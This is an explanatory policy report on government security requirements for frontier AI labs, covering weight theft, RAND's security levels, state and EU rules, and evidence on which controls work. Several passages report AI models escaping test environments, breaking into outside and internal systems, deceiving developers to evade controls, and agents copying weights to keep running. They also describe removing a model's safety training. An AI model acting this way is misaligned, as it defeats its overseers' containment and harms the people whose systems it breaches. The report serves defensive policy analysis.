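# Can governments set useful technical security requirements for AI labs?

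## What would a security rule for AI labs protect, and why not leave it to the labs?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A security rule for AI labs is any law, licence condition or contract term by which a government requires them to protect those models from theft and tampering, and to keep a model under test from getting out of its test environment. Governments have good reasons to want such rules, but the rules are hard to write because few officials can tell which protective measures work. A government can require labs only to report on their security, or it can specify the measures itself. Between these options are rules that set a goal, demand a plan or order a test, and industries from electricity to card payments have already operated under such rules. Whether any of these approaches makes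 sense for AI labs depends on what a lab has to lose, who would take it, and how well the lab would protect it without being required to.

### What a lab has to protect

Most of the worry concerns the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They make up most of a trained model, and whoever copies them can run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them partly because they are the product of all the costly data, research and computing power that go into a model. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids paying for any of this, but still needs hardware to run the model, at a price then below half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights.

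There was also a practical reason. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and hardly anyone in a lab needs to read the whole file, so a lab can keep them in a few places and has some chance of noticing if someone tries to copy them out. These measures would do less to protect the architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

A lab cannot recall stolen weights, and whoever has them can soon remove the safeguards it trained into the model. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic before leading the nonprofit Palisade Research, described how his group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model Meta had released openly, for a few hundred dollars.

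Training methods may be as valuable as model weights, and they are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while a stolen method improves every model the thief later trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A method can also be passed on in a short conversation. The 20 specialists consulted for the paper worried most about people, such as employees who take bribes, spies who apply for jobs, and researchers who say too much at conferences. Security staff at AI labs also had a newer worry, that the lab's own coding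 assistant might show users material from projects they have no permission to see.

A security rule would also protect a lab's internal systems, including the code stores, staff accounts, message channels and servers through which an intruder would reach everything else. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, says a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took information about its technology. The commentary's main concern is models that outsiders never see. Labs keep versions without safeguards for evaluation, and they train others to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study the behaviour. Staff run such models in test environments, closed-off computer systems from which a model should not be able to reach the internet or the rest of the lab's network. These environments do not always contain the models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several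 of its models had found a way out and broken into an outside company, Hugging Face, according to *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026). The models also got into OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, called attack vectors, in nine categories. Many are mundane, like the one that began the breach at LastPass, a company that stores passwords. Attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. Other attack vectors involve extortion, eavesdropping on the signals a computer gives off, or an armed break-in. They are largely independent, so strong defenses against one don't make up for weak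 defenses against another. For example, a lab with excellent passwords can still lose its weights if an attacker finds a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

In a distillation attack, the attacker puts huge numbers of questions to a model through its ordinary public interface and trains another model on the answers. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses the model as a customer and doesn't need to break in. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that six China-based AI firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

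The security a lab needs depends on who might attack it. RAND graded attackers by the size of the operation they can mount and defined a security level for each grade, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Size of a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | One person of limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers in search of easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
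| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access |
| SL4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

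Insiders share a row with crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, though the measures overlap only in part. The attacker's headcount and budget both rise tenfold from SL3 to SL4. From SL4 to SL5, the headcount rises tenfold again and the budget a hundredfold. A state can also intercept communications and give its operatives legal cover. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations of the SL4 size a year. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for attackers below the two highest classes. RAND also warned that its judgements may understate the danger, since state attackers often stay inside a network undetected for years and many of their operations never become public.

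Each level has a list of controls, which are individual protective measures. With the help of the specialists it interviewed, RAND scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. As a starting point, it put the controls against that vector in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Each level also includes the controls from the levels below it. SL2 includes hardware security keys for staff and keeping the weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds two independent layers of defence and software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and a network with no outside connection wherever the weights are not serving customers. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly"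 claim this for a system at SL5. In 2024, RAND thought labs could not yet reach SL5 and expected them to need help from national security agencies to do so.

This scale has two limits as the basis for a rule. RAND offered the lists as guidance for security teams and said they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The scale also covers only the theft of weights. The study did not cover tampering or harmful use by customers, and none of the 38 attack vectors begins with a model acting on its own, so a lab could rate high on the scale and still have a test environment that leaks.

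### Where the labs stand

In February 2024 Ladish, who had left Anthropic two years earlier, made what he called an informed guess that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for instance, allowed only approved programs to run and limited outgoing data, although it enforced that limit in the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

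The same commentary lists lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 that had little to do with advanced attackers. In March, a misconfigured content system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code by mistake. In April, a group of unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release.

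In the most recent estimate, from December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the account. Mehta's version of the same story, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3. This evidence is thin, and none of it comes from an audit that outsiders can read. Still, estimates made almost three years apart agree that the leading labs can keep out most criminals, or nearly can, but could not keep out a state that made a serious effort. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design for the top of the scale, with purpose-built SL5 facilities that run fixed software and have very limited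 connections to the outside.

### The case for leaving it to the labs

Labs already know that their weights are valuable, since the weights are their main property, and their engineers know the systems around them better than any official will. Labs have also acted without being required to. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers in 2022, one of them Ladish, to a few dozen people two years later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review of twelve companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the protection of model weights as one of those elements.

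Rules also have drawbacks. Overly strict ones could slow innovation, keep small firms out and weaken the United States against its competitors (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*), while self-regulation burdens nobody. The stronger levels of security also restrict researchers' travel, remote work and ordinary talk with colleagues. And it is not obvious that government knows better than the labs, since several US intelligence agencies, as well as Google and Microsoft, have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending.

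A lab bears only part of the loss when its weights are stolen. If a foreign intelligence service copies them, the lab loses some of its lead and some revenue. If a criminal group then uses the model to attack hospitals, or someone gets its help with a biological weapon, people outside the lab bear the harm. A lab's security can therefore be reasonable given its own potential losses but too weak to protect everyone else.

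A simple 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting scholars at the University of Maryland, shows how large the shortfall can get. In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend on security. Each extra million lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the one before. The firm stops when the next million would save it less than a million in expected losses.

The numbers that follow are invented. Let z be a lab's security spending in millions of dollars, and let the probability that someone steals its weights be

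p(z) = 0.2 / (0.1z + 1)

A lab that spends nothing then runs a 20% risk. If a theft would cost the lab L million dollars, it wants the lowest total of expected loss and security bill, p(z) × L + z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(0.1z + 1)² = 0.02 × L

For a lab that would lose $1,000 million, the right-hand side is 20, so 0.1z + 1 is about 4.47. The lab spends about $35 million, which leaves a 4.5% risk.

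Suppose the theft would cost society $10 billion, including the lab's own loss. The right-hand side becomes 200, the best level of spending rises to about $131 million, and the risk falls to 1.4%. Stopping at $35 million still makes sense for the lab, because spending a further $97 million would reduce its own expected loss by only about $31 million. The same spending would reduce society's expected loss by about $306 million.

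The result depends heavily on how much harm falls on others. If the total loss were $1,500 million, the best amount to spend would be about $45 million, and a shortfall of $10 million would hardly be worth a regulator's time. So the case for a rule depends on what one believes thieves could do with a stolen model, and people who disagree about rules often disagree about that. Mitch and colleagues also base the choice of regime on how much harm people expect, with catastrophic harm giving grounds for strict government standards and milder harm for voluntary schemes.

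A lab may have more reason to prevent theft than the example allows, because a disastrous theft could finish the company and many people who work at labs care about catastrophic risks for their own sake. Competition weakens that incentive, because a lab that pays for strong security when its competitors do not falls behind them. Ladish estimated, without much confidence, that SL5 would cost perhaps a third of a lab's whole budget. He expected existing incentives to bring companies to SL3, a few of them to SL4, and none to SL5, and the little that has been published since fits that forecast. The bodies that set up security regimes in nuclear power, chemicals and health care also assumed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

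### Four kinds of rule and a dilemma

Even if labs spend too little on security, what a government should require of them is still an open question. The possible rules fall into four kinds, which differ considerably in what an official must know to write them.

- A disclosure rule makes a firm report its practices or its incidents, to the public or to an authority.
- A prescriptive rule names the control that a firm must install, and often how.
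- An outcome rule states a result, for example that a crime syndicate must not be able to copy the weights, and leaves the means to the firm.
- A management rule makes a firm assess its own risks, write a security plan and follow it.

An official who doubts her own expertise will lean towards requiring disclosure, since she can ask for a report without knowing which controls work. But a lab can truthfully report that it is only at SL3 and do nothing to close the gap. In the example, the lab still stands to lose $1,000 million and still spends $35 million, unless customers, investors or courts penalise it for what it has disclosed.

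A rule that prescribes a control does change what labs do, but the control may be the wrong one. For example, specialists interviewed by RAND disagreed about capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought such caps were extremely useful and didn't hinder legitimate work much, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. A government that mandates the cap is relying on the first group being right. If that group is wrong, the lab will have spent millions and will pass inspection, but the weights will be no harder to steal. Outcome rules and management rules leave the choice of controls to the lab, but then someone in government has to judge whether the lab chose well.

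## What must AI labs do or report about security today?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union specifies exactly how an AI lab must protect its models. California requires the largest labs to publish a plan, follow it and report their most serious incidents, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. The US federal government has asked labs for access, audits and good practice, but cannot require any of these. The EU goes furthest, because its AI Act requires a lab to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and an accompanying code lists measures that would help a lab comply.

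### California: a published plan

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the law's duties apply to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company uses cybersecurity to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Unreleased" most naturally means weights that the lab has not given to the public, so the phrase should also cover a model that customers use online while its weights stay on the lab's servers.

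These words do not set a required level of protection. If one lab promises in its framework to defend against intelligence agencies and another promises to defend against amateur hackers, both comply as long as they keep their promises. The more ambitious lab faces greater legal risk, because it has made more promises that it could break. A company must also explain how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, but *SB 53* does not make any particular standard binding.

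The ten topics do not include training methods. They cover escape from a test environment indirectly, because the framework must address catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models.

Outsiders may learn least from the security part of a framework, which is the part that would show whether the weights are safe. Companies can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. This is reasonable because attackers can read the document too.

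The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers actual catastrophic harm, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

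If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's weights and nobody came to harm, the lab would not have to tell California. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has reported any injuries from that incident, so the duty to report would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much danger the deception revealed.

No inspector visits the labs under SB 53. The state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, and would probably first hear of one from an employee, since the law protects staff who report violations. A fine of that size would hardly change what the lab in the earlier example spends, since it already stands to lose $1,000 million. The California Legislature states in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that the law aims for more transparency and that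 models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation.

California has since passed a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches" that would let developers shut down their systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September 2026 to speed up its implementation, as Colvin reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026). A kill switch could help when a model misbehaves on the lab's own machines, but it can't stop a thief from running a stolen copy elsewhere. Two bills introduced in 2025 had already proposed ways to organise outside checks. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public registry of AI auditors.

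### New York and Illinois: an office and an audit

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large developers. They must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

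The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher on security than California's SB 53. It would have required labs to report the theft or escape of model weights if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Companies dislike following different rules in each state, which puts pressure on states to word later laws like the first one.

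Illinois's SB 315 will require labs to have an independent compliance audit every year starting in 2028, according to *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An outside assessor can check whether a lab follows its published commitments. But the audit covers only the duties a lab already has, so a lab that has promised little about protecting its weights can pass while doing little to protect them. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

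### Washington: access, an accord and advice

President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It directs federal agencies to develop a scheme that lets labs give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that this does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

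Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. The White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*, a column from August 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the text was still not public in mid-October, and that it was unclear which models it covered and who was allowed to see it. Conner calls the scheme a de facto licensing system, although it is formally voluntary. Semafor's columnist gave a less worrying explanation for the secrecy, which was that there was not yet much of a method to hide. He thought the scheme's real use was to give the government early knowledge of what new models could do.

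Either way, the scheme covers the cybersecurity risks that a model poses to others, not how well the lab protects the model. A lab could hand over every new model on time and still keep the weights on a poorly defended server.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 addresses the labs' own conduct more directly. Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and the text leaves room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

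The most technical American document is also voluntary. On 16 October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The practices address a problem that RAND's scale leaves out. In what the agencies call a "control incident", the AI system itself takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. If an outsider tricks the model into the same actions, the agencies count them as instructed and classify the event primarily as something else. A control incident need not cause injury or financial loss, and the agencies added a category for near-misses. An escape like the one in July would therefore count without anyone having to show that it caused deaths or involved deception.

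The advice itself is fairly concrete, as summarised in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*:

- Give an agent only the access it needs, run it on infrastructure that the lab uses once and then discards, and let it reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway.
- Look for ways in which an agent could keep itself running or get back in later, in particular by copying model weights or by using the lab's computers to run a model unobserved.
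- Be able to block, contain or shut down an agent quickly.
- Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up frequently.
- Assess the risks before each training run or evaluation, and start only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied.

The agencies also recommend drills, severity scores and independent external auditors. Their guidance is voluntary, but it is close to what a prescriptive rule for test environments might contain.

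OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes similar measures. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company restricted what models can do inside their test environments, isolated them further with virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real one), and cut the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. It now thinks labs should train frontier models with no live internet access, which is stricter than the agencies' monitored gateway. It also red-teams its defenses by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI learned from the incident not to rely on isolation alone, so it also monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools. This is the company's own account, and the reviewers it names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

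Congress has not passed a law requiring such practices. Pending proposals include mandatory NSA reviews of new models, incident reporting, independent audits and a draft federal bill from Anthropic, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In November, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, was rewriting it and had not yet secured the continued support of its Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain with Trump still in the White House (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

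*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published anonymously in November, is a proposal with no legal force, though it could easily be mistaken for a rule. It would give federal agencies six months to set hazard levels for AI models, much as the US Department of Energy grades nuclear hazards, and to set safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the labs and test whether those safeguards protect a model from theft and misuse. The proposal does not list the safeguards, so the difficult work of specifying them would fall to the agencies.

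### The European Union: an adequate level of protection

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

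The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission can demand information about a lab's security, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

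Article 55 sets an outcome rule, but "adequate" does not specify which attackers the defences must stop or how likely they must be to hold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, provides much of this detail. Signing it is voluntary. Labs that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while others must show this in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

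A signatory must write a security goal that states which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others the lab should expect given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The minimum is roughly RAND's SL3, which an earlier draft mentioned by name. The lab first judges whether it must also plan for intelligence agencies, and the Commission can question that judgement later.

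An appendix then sets objectives and lists measures for each. Among other things, a lab should:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for use;
- restrict and regularly review who and what can reach them;
- run background checks on staff with access;
- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out;
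- test its defences, for instance through red-team tests.

A lab may replace most of these with another control that achieves the same objective. This matters for controls that specialists disagree about. For example, the appendix mentions limits on output rates, which are similar to the data caps that RAND's specialists disagreed about. A lab that thinks such limits do more harm than good can propose something else, but it has to convince the Commission.

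The code also treats theft differently than SB 53 does. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has died. Such breaches expressly include the copying out of weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. A lab could therefore have to report a theft to EU officials but not to California's.

Even so, a company can satisfy the paperwork requirements in Europe and California without being secure. METR (2025) published an example framework, with sample text and blanks for a company to fill in, that draws mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that the framework might not fully comply with either, and said it did not believe the framework was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

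### Britain's pledge and the labs' own frameworks

Labs began publishing security promises before any of these laws applied. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also endorsed investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. In January 2025, the British government published a voluntary code of thirteen principles on AI cybersecurity for developers and users of AI systems in general.

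Most of the resulting frameworks have an if-then structure, in which a company names a capability that could let a model do severe harm, such as real help with a biological weapon, and promises stronger protection once a model reaches it. All twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set such capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels, and its 2025 version used RAND's scale to express how much security each level called for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on security risk management. Its table of contents closely follows the vocabulary of the European code, including the term "systemic risk acceptance determination". This suggests that the code already influences how labs write their frameworks, though it isn't yet possible to see whether it changes what they do.

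A company can also change its framework. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter security standard to a new model, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The change may have been justified, since such insiders are very hard to stop. SB 53 would allow a similar change today if the company published the new version and its justification within 30 days.

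In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of these documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice on each criterion from across the twelve would have scored only 52%. The scores cover whole documents, of which security is one part, and they measure what companies have written. A lab's actual defences may be better or worse than its framework suggests.

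### The rules by kind

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Kind | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure rule, with a management rule whose content the lab chooses | No routine check; attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure rule | State office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audit of compliance | Independent assessor |
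| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for labs | Government access to models | Federal agencies |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Audits of safety | Internal and external auditors |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | List of controls and procedures | Nobody is obliged to |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | Outcome rule | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Management rule, with listed controls and equivalent measures | European Commission |

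In the US, the binding rules mostly require disclosure, and specific controls appear only in non-binding documents. Only the EU combines a legal duty to be secure with a list of measures and large fines, and the European Commission decides whether a lab's protection is adequate.

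## Does anyone know which security measures work?

Researchers have good evidence that a few common measures work against common attacks, but almost none for the measures needed to stop an intelligence agency. When the European Commission judges whether a lab's protection is "adequate", it can use data for the lower levels of RAND's scale, but it has little more than expert opinion for the upper levels.

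No authority collects the evidence on security controls and ranks them by how well they work (Woods and Seymour, 2024, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*). Three years earlier, *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) relied on academic studies and concluded that nobody could yet say which measures reduce harm. The 2024 review added reports by insurers and security companies, which know more about who suffered losses. It found 18 studies that compared real organisations' controls with the incidents they had. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer that is also the source of some of the evidence.

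### Why security is hard to measure

A vaccine trial counts infections among people who got the same dose and people who got none. Testing a security control this way would be difficult because break-ins are hard to count. A user who finds that someone has been in her account may change the password and tell nobody. If she tells her employer, the employer may not tell the company that runs the login system. For these reasons, reported break-ins fall short of the real number, according to Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* Thefts by states are even harder to count, because the thieves try to stay hidden and the victim still has a copy of whatever they took.

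Serious breaches are also rare at any one firm, so a clean record proves little. Imagine that five labs go three years without anyone stealing their weights, and that they would all have noticed a theft. If each lab runs the same risk p every year, the chance of fifteen clean lab-years is

(1 − p)¹⁵

With p at 18%, this chance is still about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard the clean record can't rule out a yearly risk that high. It would take about 60 clean lab-years to rule out a risk above 5%, and about 300 to rule out one above 1%. By then the models, the labs' systems and the attackers' methods would have changed many times. For the same reason, nobody could tell whether a lab met an outcome rule that capped the risk of theft at 1% a year.

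Attackers also choose which flaws to exploit, so testing security measures against randomly chosen flaws can mislead. In 2019 Such and colleagues tested Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic controls that firms need for certain government contracts. They picked 200 known software flaws at random from a list of ten thousand and asked how four imaginary firms would fare. The flaws affected the firms in 137 cases, and the scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. Woods and Seymour explain that this figure is a poor guide to real attacks, because attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws and pick the ones that get them furthest for the least effort. The researchers who ran the test also assumed that firms install software fixes promptly, which many don't.

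Once a defence is common, attackers look for ways around it. Some login systems used to show the user a code on her phone and ask her to confirm that it matched the one on her screen. Attackers who already had the password sent one request after another until the user approved one to make them stop. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) no longer accept this kind of confirmation and require users to copy the code from one device to the other.

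Finally, careful firms differ from careless ones in many ways. In 2022 the security companies Arete and Cyentia looked at victims of ransomware, which locks a firm's files until the firm pays. Of the firms that used multi-factor login, which asks for something besides a password, 69% paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step does nothing to recover locked files, so the gap probably arises because firms that use it are also better prepared in other ways. Comparing firms can also make controls look less effective than they are. Financial firms invest in the best controls and still suffer many attacks, because attackers target them more often.

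Differences in size between firms can make it hard to see the effect of their security measures. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in how often criminals abused its servers. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

### Login codes, hardening and patches

Multi-factor login usually means a code from the user's phone or a touch on a small hardware key. Microsoft could test it on a large scale because it runs the login systems of many companies and public bodies. Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft started with accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed the logs of a sample and decided whether an intruder had got into each account. They found 1,525 compromised accounts with multi-factor login and 15,195 without.

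The reviewers had seen only a small part of the problem, so the team borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for things people underreport, such as drug use. From random samples of all accounts, they estimated what share of the compromised ones the reviewers had caught. This was 2 to 3% for accounts with multi-factor login and about 0.2% for the rest. Dividing by these shares gave totals of about 59,000 and 7.1 million compromised accounts, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of all accounts in each group. The reduction in risk is therefore

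1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%

The estimate depends heavily on that 0.2%, but even a large error in it would not change the conclusion. If the reviewers had actually caught five times as large a share of the compromised accounts without multi-factor login, the reduction would still be about 96%.

A more serious objection is that employers decide which accounts need multi-factor login, and employers that require it may be more careful in general. A second test in the same paper largely answers this. Of 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, 7,861 had multi-factor login and attackers had tried the stolen password on them. The attackers failed 98.6% of the time. They already had the right password, so an employer's general carefulness can explain little of this. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's own app in just under 1%.

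Microsoft sells this kind of protection and had little reason to publish a bad result, but Google reported similar findings for its users in 2019. Its login checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of mass phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords. They stopped 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

The same control looks much weaker in insurance data. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, asked firms which of eleven controls they had and compared the answers with their claims. Woods and Seymour report these results, among others:

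| Control | How many times less likely firms with it were to make a claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening (closing off functions and connections that nobody needs) | 5.58 |
| Tight management of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

Multi-factor login ranked last of the eleven controls. This can be consistent with Microsoft's result, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted firms. A firm that reports using multi-factor login may have left it off an old server or a contractor's account, and an intruder needs only one way in. Marsh McLennan's customers may also face more capable attackers than the average Microsoft user. And because the broker looked at each control separately, the ranking may partly reflect which firms tend to have which controls.

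Several data sets suggest that prompt patching (installing software fixes) helps. Coalition found that customers with one unrepaired critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Firms running software that its maker no longer supported had 3.69 times the odds of a claim. But a law requiring firms to fix every flaw within a set number of days would have wasted a lot of work, because attackers never use most flaws. US agencies instead paid for public catalogues of flaws, including a CISA list of those that attackers are known to have exploited, so that firms can fix the dangerous ones first.

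Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one, and that laws mandating specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first claim fits the evidence well, but the second goes beyond it, because the studies compared firms with and without a control and did not look at what happens when a law requires one. A rule could also specify how firms must run a control. For example, it could require a hardware key for every account that can reach a lab's model weights, with no exceptions, and an assessor could check that.

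Such rankings are also limited by what researchers can observe. Much of the data comes from scans of the parts of a network that face the internet. Controls deep inside a firm are harder to study without its cooperation, and most of RAND's recommendations for protecting weights are controls of this kind.

### A trial of phishing training

If a security measure is assigned at random, both the group that gets it and the group that doesn't will include careful and careless people. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial. UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider, randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in four groups got some form of training whenever they clicked the link, ranging from a page of general tips to an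 interactive exercise about the email that had just fooled them. The fifth group saw only an error page.

The trained groups clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 31% fell for one about the vacation policy. A firm without a control group that happened to send the vacation email first and the password email last would have concluded that its training had worked very well. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

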